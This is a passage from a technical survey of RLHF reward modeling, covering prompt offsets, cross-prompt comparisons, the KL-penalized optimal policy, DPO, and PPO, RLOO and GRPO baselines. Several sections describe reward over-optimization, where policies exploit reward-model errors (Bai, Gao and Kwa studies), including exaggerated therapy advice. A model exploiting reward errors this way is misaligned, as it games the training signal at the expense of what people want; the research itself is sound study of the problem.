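The second part of the squared-error loss fixes the prompt offset in rating regression. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared rating regression with Bradley–Terry training on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2. When each model picked the best of four responses to a prompt, the average grades of the picks differed by 0.016 points, well within the margin of error. When each selected the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the regression model's selection was better by 0.180 points. The researchers tuned the two models separately, so the loss isn't the only difference between them. Still, the gap appeared only when prompts were pooled, as one would expect if the offset caused it.

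A scale based on grades is also affected by differences in how strictly annotators grade, which the study of aesthetic judgments found. If a strict annotator grades all the responses to one prompt and a generous annotator grades all the responses to another, the model will learn an offset that reflects the annotators. Comparisons within a prompt avoid this error because they record only the difference between two responses, and an annotator's strictness affects both equally. For the same reason, they don't measure the overall level of a prompt's responses.

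### Comparing responses to different prompts

Another option is to keep using comparisons but let them cross prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that nothing in the Bradley–Terry model requires both responses to answer the same prompt. An annotator would see two prompts, each with a response, and say which response serves its prompt better. The loss becomes

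loss = −log σ(r(x₁, chosen) − r(x₂, rejected)),

and the offsets of x₁ and x₂ no longer cancel. In the earlier example, the original scores imply a 98% chance that people prefer the first response to prompt A over the first response to prompt B, since the difference is 4. After adding 5 to the scores for B, the difference is −1 and the chance is 27%. Asking people to make that comparison would show which version is closer to the truth. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant for the whole model would remain free.

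Sun and colleagues instead want more accurate labels. They assume that annotators are more likely to choose the better response when the true gap in quality is larger. One model's responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, so labels for such pairs are noisy. In one of their examples, the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve, and annotators label 67% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the spread in quality doubles, accuracy rises to 78%. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, because average response quality also varies between prompts. They prove that labels for cross-prompt pairs are therefore more accurate, provided that quality within each prompt follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and that annotators' accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

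The experiments, which also appear in Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, support this within limits. The team used six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either between responses to the same prompt or between responses to different prompts, and had each reward model pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. The reward models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better responses.

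The advantage of training across prompts depended on how similar the responses were. When the team paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses to the same prompt, training on those pairs often produced a reward model that gave no improvement, while training across prompts worked much better. When they paired the best response with the worst, comparing across prompts brought little benefit but did no clear harm. The gaps within randomly chosen pairs were about as small as those within the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets have the same problem.

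However, the labels for these comparisons came from an existing reward model rather than from people, with random errors added according to the gap between the model's scores. For a given gap, this simulated annotator is therefore as reliable across prompts as within them. That assumption is the one most in doubt for people. A person can say which of two poems is better, but may have no stable answer to whether a poem is better than a piece of tax advice. Comparing responses to similar questions may be a workable compromise. Sun and colleagues mention an existing method, relative preference optimization, that does this and gives more weight to responses that resemble each other.

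The best-of-500 test also measures only how well a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. It shows that a model can learn this ranking from comparisons across prompts, but not whether its scores are comparable between prompts, which Sun and colleagues didn't test separately.

### Learning from users' reactions

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gets absolute labels without asking annotators for grades. It starts from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. A language model read each user's message after a response and sorted the reaction into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. Most messages contain no feedback on the previous response. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The team used context to relabel some neutral messages as positive, for instance when users asked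 engaged follow-up questions, and dropped the rest. This left about 186,000 responses, each labeled with one of the four remaining levels.

For each response, the reward model estimates the probabilities that the user's satisfaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the levels without assuming that they are evenly spaced. Each label applies to a single response, so shifting all the predictions for a prompt changes the loss, as it does in rating regression.

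To test whether scores are comparable across prompts, Peng and colleagues took 948 responses from conversations outside the training data, some with positive reactions and some with negative ones. They measured how often a response with a positive reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction, regardless of which prompts they answered. WildReward did clearly better than several reward models trained on comparisons. But the test labels came from the same source and automatic procedure as WildReward's training labels, which gave it an advantage unrelated to whether its scores share a common scale.

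WildReward's advantage disappeared in a test on independent grades. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to select HelpSteer responses, the selected responses had an average grade of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for the six ordinary reward models. Part of the reason may be that what annotators consider helpful differs from what satisfies users.

Users' reactions can also distort the scale for whole classes of prompts. People often complain when a chatbot refuses a request, even when the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels distorted in this way, a tiny part of the dataset. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model without this correction, its accuracy on tests where refusing is the better response fell from 90% to 29%.

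Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train a language model, raising its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used the reward model ArmoRM. The training used only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt, so the gain did not depend on scores being comparable across prompts.

### Which uses need a common scale

The following uses depend only on differences within a prompt, so any prompt offset is harmless:

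- **Best-of-n sampling.** The reward model chooses among responses to one prompt.
- **Building preference pairs.** A developer takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt as the chosen and rejected examples for a method such as DPO.
- **Group-based training.** Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rescales each reward against those of other responses to the same prompt, so, as Demir and colleagues point out, it never needs a common scale.
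- **Comparing policies on the same prompts.** Each prompt adds the same offset to both policies' averages, so it cancels.

Other uses compare scores between prompts, and an offset can change their results:

- **Filtering data.** Keeping the top 30% of a dataset means deciding how many responses to take from each prompt.
- **Thresholds.** A rule that blocks every response with a score below 2 is stricter on prompts with low offsets.
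- **Routing.** A system that sends a prompt to a larger model whenever the smaller model's response scores below a cutoff needs the cutoff to mean the same thing for every prompt. If the system scores both models' responses and compares them, the offset cancels.
- **Comparing policies on different prompts.** Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five policies different mixes of prompts in 20 different ways. With some reward models, the ranking by average score never differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts, but with others it differed in as many as 12 of the 20 cases.

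## What the KL penalty does and does not limit

Prompt offsets also have no effect on the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective. This policy has an exact formula, in which the offsets cancel and the penalty's weight β and the scale of the reward together determine how far the policy is from the reference policy.

### The policy that maximizes the objective

For a single prompt x, the objective is a sum over all possible responses y:

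Σ π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximizes it as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. It then divides by the normalizer Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses to x, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

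To see that no other policy does better, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of the RLHF course.

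Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the products are 0.5, 0.3 · e ≈ 0.82 and 0.2 · e² ≈ 1.48. They add up to 2.79, and dividing by this sum gives the optimal policy:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
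| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

A policy that always gave the third response would have a reward of 2 and a KL of log(1 / 0.2), or 1.61. With β = 1, its objective is 2 − 1.61 = 0.39, which is lower than both the untrained reference policy's 0.70 and the optimum's 1.03.

Adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies each product, and therefore their sum, by e⁵, so the probabilities stay the same. Each prompt has its own normalizer, so the probabilities also stay the same when the offset differs from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy, so the arbitrary offsets of a scalar reward model can't change which policy is best.

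Multiplying the rewards by a constant changes the optimum. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with β = 1 give the same policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 0.5, because r and β enter the formula only as the ratio r / β. A value of β that suits one reward model may therefore make the penalty far too weak or too strong for another whose rewards are on a different scale.

Developers often set the KL coefficient β so low that the optimal policy is very far from the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, a one-point gap multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Bai and colleagues used 0.001. The KL in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, and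 they suspected that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Something else, such as the limited number of updates, must have kept their policy from moving further.

The formula thus describes the policy that training moves toward, rather than the one it ends with. Nobody can list every response to a prompt, so, as Zhao explains, the policy samples some responses, receives rewards for them and improves step by step. A response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a particular long text can be so improbable that training will never sample it.

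### Training on comparisons directly

The rearranged formula expresses a reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. Rafailov and colleagues used this to derive direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. When the chosen and the rejected response answer the same prompt, the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry loss is

r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

= β · log(π*(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β · log(π*(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)).

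Each reward also contains the term β · log Z(x), but it is the same for both responses and cancels. Without this cancellation the method would be impractical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β · log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x))).

The policy is therefore also a scalar reward model, whose score for a response is β times the log-ratio. In the three-response example with β = 1, the log-ratios of the optimal policy are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z(x), which is 1.03. DPO recovers the gaps between the rewards exactly, but the offset depends on the normalizer and does not measure how good the responses to that prompt are.

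Each DPO training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the policy's implied scores are wrong. A pair has a weight of 0.95 if those scores favour the rejected response by three points, and 0.05 if they favour the chosen response by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without these weights could cause the language model to degenerate. In their tests of sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

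The cancellation fails if the responses answer different prompts, x₁ and x₂. The difference between the rewards then includes the unknown term β · (log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)). DPO therefore can't use the cross-prompt comparisons that Sun and colleagues propose unless the normalizers can be estimated. Ratings of single responses have the same problem. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024), which trains on such ratings, has to learn the missing term for each prompt explicitly. A scalar reward model can be trained on comparisons across prompts, so DPO depends more on within-prompt comparisons than ordinary RLHF does.

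### Why distance from the reference matters

A reward model learns from comparisons of responses written by earlier models, often by the reference policy itself, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations.

Bai and colleagues showed how such scores can go wrong by writing two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and detailed but contained errors, such as the wrong number of electors. Their reward models strongly preferred the second. The team suspected that this happened because a person wrote the answer, whereas all the models' training responses came from language models.

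Reinforcement learning in effect searches for errors in the reward model, because it makes any response with a high score more likely. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second reward model gave lower scores than the first. The policy had learned to produce responses that the first model overrated because of errors the second didn't share. The test can't detect errors that both models share, so it probably understates the problem.

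The team also saw over-optimization in the policies' behaviour. At one stage, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any slightly sensitive question, for instance recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were still well inside it. A single KL divergence for the whole policy doesn't show that the policy is over-optimized on one kind of prompt but could still improve on another.

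### The square root of KL

Bai and colleagues noticed in 2022 that the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the KL divergence.

Their explanation applies to small changes in the policy. The KL divergence is zero at the starting point and can't be negative, so it starts out flat and grows with the square of the change. There is no reason to expect the reward to be at a peak before training, so it grows in direct proportion to the change. Reward therefore grows with the square root of KL.

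The three-response example shows the same pattern, even though its changes aren't especially small. Moving from the reference to the optimum for β = 1 raises the average reward by 0.65, with a KL of 0.32. For β = 0.5, the reward rises by 1.06, with a KL of 0.92. Dividing each gain by the square root of its KL gives 1.14 and 1.11.

Bai and colleagues guessed that the relation might be an upper limit on the reward that a policy can reach for a given KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias later proved such a limit in a simplified setting (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026). If the true rewards of the available responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, no policy with a KL of K can raise the average true reward by more than s · √(2K). But the relation alone isn't enough to tell whether the learned reward still matches what people want.

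### Over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the learned reward diverges from the real one. Asking people to judge policies throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the gold model rose and then fell.

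With d as the square root of the KL from the initial policy, simple formulas fit the gold score well:

- Best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and on the method. In both formulas, a describes the initial gain and b describes how quickly over-optimization reduces it. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a / (2b). The researchers chose that formula using data with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

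Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from the optimization because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL as a smaller policy's.

With a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher learned reward at a given KL, but its gold score at that KL was no higher. The penalty only limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, much as stopping training early would have. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warned that the finding about the penalty could be sensitive to training settings, and they tested it with only one size of policy and reward model.

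"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) found that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and its gold score started to fall at a higher KL. Policy changes unrelated to the reward can still add to the KL, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

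*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to DPO and related methods, which don't use a reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. These methods also over-optimized, and the formula for reinforcement learning fit their win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Judges often favour longer responses, but correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimization.

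Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data can't support further gains, so a developer with more comparisons can afford a larger KL, but only slightly. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by just 40%.

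To test the formula, the researchers labeled data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of those labels. When the labels had no noise, the predicted dependence on M explained at least 97% of the variation in the peak gold score. With noisy labels and the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fit about equally well. Instead of training policies, the researchers sampled 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and either picked the highest-scoring one or reweighted them all by exp(r / β), as in the exact solution. The results support the formula for those two procedures, but reinforcement learning can use KL much less efficiently.

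### Clipping limits a different distance

PPO and GRPO have another mechanism that keeps the policy from changing too fast, and it is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Both algorithms collect responses from a recent snapshot of the policy and then use them for one or more updates. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, they calculate

ρ = probability under the current policy / probability under the snapshot.

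Clipping removes the incentive to push ρ, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability in the snapshot, beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a token belongs to a response with an above-average reward, the update stops favouring it once its probability is 20% higher than in the snapshot. But the next batch of responses comes from a new snapshot, and the range is then measured from the token's probability in that snapshot. After ten rounds, a token could be about six times (1.2¹⁰) as likely as at the start without ρ leaving the range.

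The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far in total from a fixed reference policy, while clipping limits how fast the policy changes. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) includes both terms in one objective, and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses both, with a β of 0.04 for the penalty.

Slower changes can still keep the policy closer to the initial policy if training ends after a fixed number of steps. Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's limit on each step made the KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. This limit also seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they couldn't explain.

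Some recipes measure the KL penalty from a later policy than the one training started with. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes training in several rounds, where the policy at the start of each round becomes the new reference. The penalty then limits the distance within a round, but the policy can drift further with every round. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the experiments on models trained from scratch had no separate reference, so the penalty applied to the distance from the policy snapshot. Without this penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when the only reward came at the end of a response. This result supports controlling each update, but it doesn't show whether a policy should stay close to its starting point.

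### When a small KL allows a large error

A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the reward is trustworthy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows this by treating the learned reward as the true value of a response plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

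Suppose that a reward above t has a probability of 1 / t³ under the reference policy, which is a heavy tail. Now change the policy so that it produces such responses with a probability of 10 / t. They add at least 10 points to the average reward, because each is worth more than t. The table shows the KL cost, with a light tail for comparison, where the reference probability is e^(−t):

| Reward threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
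|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the same gain while its KL divergence shrinks toward zero, by choosing rarer and more extreme responses. It behaves almost exactly like the reference, but once in 10,000 responses it produces one with an enormous score. If that score is nearly all error, the true value barely changes. With the light tail, the same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10.

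The exact solution also does not exist in the heavy-tailed case. Z(x), the average of exp(r / β) under the reference policy, is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They therefore checked the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked light-tailed on ordinary responses from a language model, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points.

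The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and newer reward models could behave differently. Even if their errors are light-tailed, the favourable proof also requires those errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. Gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell under strong optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. The most likely explanation is that texts with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

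The heavy-tail argument proves that harmful policies with a low KL exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL would both keep growing. The practical danger therefore seems smaller than the mathematics might suggest, but a low KL alone still doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe. A bounded reward, such as a win probability, rules out this failure.

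### How recent recipes set the penalty

The first work to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, adjusted β during training. As Lambert describes it, the developers set a target KL, then raised β by up to 2% per step when the KL was above the target and lowered β by up to 2% when the KL was below. Runs therefore ended at a similar distance from the reference, which made them easier to compare. Developers have since returned to small, fixed values of β, and many recipes for training on verifiable answers omit the KL penalty.

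*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training models to reason at length, drops the KL penalty because learning to write long chains of reasoning can require a large change from the initial model. RLHF, by contrast, is supposed to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model. DAPO's reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, so there is no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero for rewards that a program can check.

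Dropping the penalty also saves memory, because training no longer needs a copy of the reference policy. The deciding reason for dropping it in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was that the policy and the reference together didn't fit on the two available GPUs. So a recipe without a penalty is not always evidence that its developers found the penalty harmful.

Lambert reports that some models that use tools over many steps are trained without the KL penalty. GLM-5's recipe removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

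According to Lambert, drift from the policy that produced the data now causes more trouble in training these agents than drift from the initial model. A response can take more than 20 turns, and the policy may change several times before it is complete. The software that generates the text can also calculate slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Recent methods, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi, therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the policy that produced them and the policy being trained.

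Without the KL penalty, the model may lose other abilities it should keep. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then doesn't refer to the original model, so nothing in it discourages forgetting. In practice, reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than this suggests. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original policy even without a penalty, because the policy learns from its own responses. They also found that the KL from the original policy, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting very well.

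None of this shows that preference training can do without the penalty. Most of the recipes that drop it rely on programs that check a final answer, which are much harder to exploit than a reward model that scores writing or advice. The evidence that learned rewards may not need the penalty is older and narrower. It consists of Bai and colleagues' remark about their very small β and Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted like early stopping. In both cases, developers still have to decide when to stop training.

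### Penalties that optimize something else

Training methods that keep the KL penalty don't always optimize the objective that the exact solution describes. Calculating the KL over all possible responses is infeasible, so training estimates it from samples. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted β times the log-ratio from each response's reward, whereas GRPO usually adds an estimate of the KL directly to the loss.

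*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that GRPO's method pushes the policy in a different direction. Changing the policy alters both the log-ratio of a response and how often the policy produces it, but differentiating the loss captures only the first effect. If the estimate is the plain log-ratio, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. GRPO instead uses the estimate q − 1 − log q, where q = π_ref / π for each token. Its average gradient is not zero, but it corresponds to a KL divergence with the two policies swapped, calculated token by token. This still pulls the policy toward the reference, but the optimal policy is no longer proportional to the reference probability times exp(r / β).

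The researchers compared the methods by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The usual GRPO penalty was stable, but subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave better results. With a β of 0.05, the Qwen model's scores were about 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, and the Llama model's were about 16% and 4% higher. Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss made several runs unstable, and putting GRPO's estimate in the reward made training collapse.

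Weaker penalties gave higher scores with both stable methods, consistent with the trend toward dropping the penalty when answers can be verified. But when the training data came from policies several updates old, a small penalty prevented instability. The rewards in these experiments came from checking answers, so they don't show which method better limits exploitation of a learned reward model.

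## How the policy update uses differences between responses

A prompt offset doesn't change which policy is best, but it can disturb the many small updates that training makes toward that policy. Each update is based on only a few sampled responses, and whether an offset disturbs it depends on how the algorithm turns a score into a change in a response's probability.

### From one score to a difference

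The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the average reward rises fastest. For a prompt x it is the average, over responses y that the policy writes, of

r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the parameters that makes response y more likely. The reward scales that change, and a negative reward reverses it. The REINFORCE algorithm samples responses and applies this formula directly.

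The formula alone gives noisy updates. Suppose the policy gives two responses a probability of one half each, and their rewards are 102 and 101. Each update makes the sampled response more likely, whichever one it is, and the better response gains only over many samples because its updates are slightly larger. Subtracting a baseline of 101.5 gives advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, so every update favours the better response.

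Subtracting a baseline b doesn't change the average update. Since π · ∇ log π = ∇π, the baseline contributes

Σ b · ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. As Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain, this works for any baseline that depends only on the prompt. A prompt offset also depends only on the prompt, so in the plain policy gradient it adds noise but no systematic error.

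Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, go further and rewrite the gradient so that the offset cancels in every single update. Leaving x out of the notation, the steps are:

1. Write the gradient as a sum over all responses: Σ r(y₁) · ∇π(y₁).
2. Subtract the policy's average reward, Σ π(y₂) · r(y₂), as the baseline.
3. Multiply r(y₁) by Σ π(y₂), which equals 1. Both rewards now sit inside the same double sum: Σ π(y₂) · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) · ∇π(y₁), over all pairs y₁ and y₂.
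4. Swap the names y₁ and y₂, which changes nothing, and average the two versions.

The result is the pairwise policy gradient, an average over pairs of responses that the policy writes to the same prompt:

½ · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) · ∇[log π(y₁) − log π(y₂)].

If response y₁ scores higher than y₂, the update makes y₁ more likely relative to y₂, in proportion to the difference between their scores. DPO's update for a pair has the same direction, but its size depends on how wrong the policy's implied scores are.

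Wu and colleagues turned this formula into an algorithm called P3O. It samples two responses to each prompt, subtracts the KL penalty from each response's reward, and updates the policy using the difference between the two results. Like PPO, it corrects for changes in the policy since the last snapshot and clips large updates. P3O-V1 clips each response's probability ratio separately, while P3O-V2 clips the change in the two responses' relative probability.

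This derivation supports the argument that the policy update needs only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. But subtracting a scalar reward model's scores gives those differences, so this is not a reason to prefer a judge that reads two responses together.

### When PPO reacts to an offset

PPO takes its baseline from a value function, a network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the text written so far. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the value function is usually another large language model that has to be trained alongside the policy. This brings the total to four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function.

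Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant if two reward models that differ only in their prompt offsets always lead to the same update on the same responses. They prove that P3O and DPO are invariant, and that PPO is not if its value function starts out the same for both reward models.

In the simplest case, PPO's advantage is r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the predicted reward. If two responses score 3 and 2 and the value function predicts 2.5, their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. Suppose a second reward model encodes the same preferences but adds 5 to every score for this prompt. If the value function still predicts 2.5, the advantages become 5.5 and 4.5, and PPO makes both responses more likely.

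However, this lasts only until the value function learns the new level. Its training target for the second reward model is 7.5, and once it predicts 7.5, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5 again. The theorem therefore concerns errors in the value function, not the objective, because a correct baseline removes the offset completely. How much these errors matter in practice depends on how well the value function predicts the offsets of prompts it has rarely or never been trained on.

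In a plain policy gradient, a wrong V(x) would add only noise. Clipping is one of two PPO features that can turn this into a systematic error. It works differently for positive and negative advantages, so an offset that turns an advantage of −0.5 into 4.5 changes which updates PPO clips.

The other feature is bootstrapping, which replaces part of the final reward with the value function's predictions for later tokens. A setting called λ controls how much is replaced. When λ is 1, the final reward counts fully for every token. When λ is lower, the influence of the reward, and of any offset in it that the value function hasn't learned, shrinks by a factor of λ for each token further from the end. With λ = 0.95, an offset of 5 adds 5 to the advantage of the last token but only 0.38 to that of a token 50 places earlier. Because the offset affects tokens near the end of a response more, its effect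 no longer averages out. A positive offset favours short responses, and a negative one favours long responses.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that bootstrapping harms PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue with λ set to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell with each reduction in λ. They attribute this to errors in the value function's predictions, but they didn't vary the prompt offsets, so offsets may account for only a small part of those errors.

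### A baseline from the other responses

An algorithm can do without a value function if it samples several responses to each prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF, uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline. For k responses to one prompt,

advantage(i) = r(i) − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1).

Leaving out the response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, which, as Lambert explains, keeps the average update exactly right.

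The advantage is also the average difference between a response's reward and the rewards of the others in its group. Zhou and colleagues prove that the whole update is Wu and colleagues' pairwise expression averaged over all pairs in the group. With two responses per prompt, RLOO is therefore the same algorithm as P3O without its clipping and snapshot correction.

GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes each response's reward and subtracts the average for the whole group, including that response. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by (k − 1) / k, where k is the number of responses in the group. The factor is the same for every response, so changing the learning rate makes up for it.

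*DeepSeekMath* observes that relative advantages suit reward models, because these usually learn from comparisons of responses to the same question. But the more pressing reasons for GRPO, which does without a value function, were practical. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a value function takes a lot of memory and computation, and the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response, especially in a long chain of reasoning.

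Estimating the baseline from a group adds little error. Zhou and colleagues compared the group average with the true expected reward for the prompt, which a perfect value function would return. The error from sampling a limited number of responses shrinks in proportion to 1 / k, while the extra error from the estimated baseline shrinks in proportion to 1 / k². With the 64 responses per prompt in *DeepSeekMath*, the extra error is negligible. But when the total number of responses is fixed, more responses per prompt mean fewer prompts, so the largest group is not always the best.

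*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) relies on this tolerance for offsets to train a coding agent on a judge's scores for unfinished attempts. The paper proves that a score only has to equal the attempt's true chance of success plus some number shared by the whole group. The agent solved 51.6% of test problems, against 49.7% for an agent trained on complete attempts and real test results, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. It did so even though the judge's scores agreed with the test results on only about 60% to 65% of pairs.

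### A worked example with four scores

Suppose a scalar reward model gives four responses to one prompt the scores 2, 1, 0 and −3. The table shows the advantages under four rules:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Score minus group average | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Score minus average of the others (RLOO) | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 | −4 |
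| Score minus group average, divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
| Win rate minus average win rate | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 |

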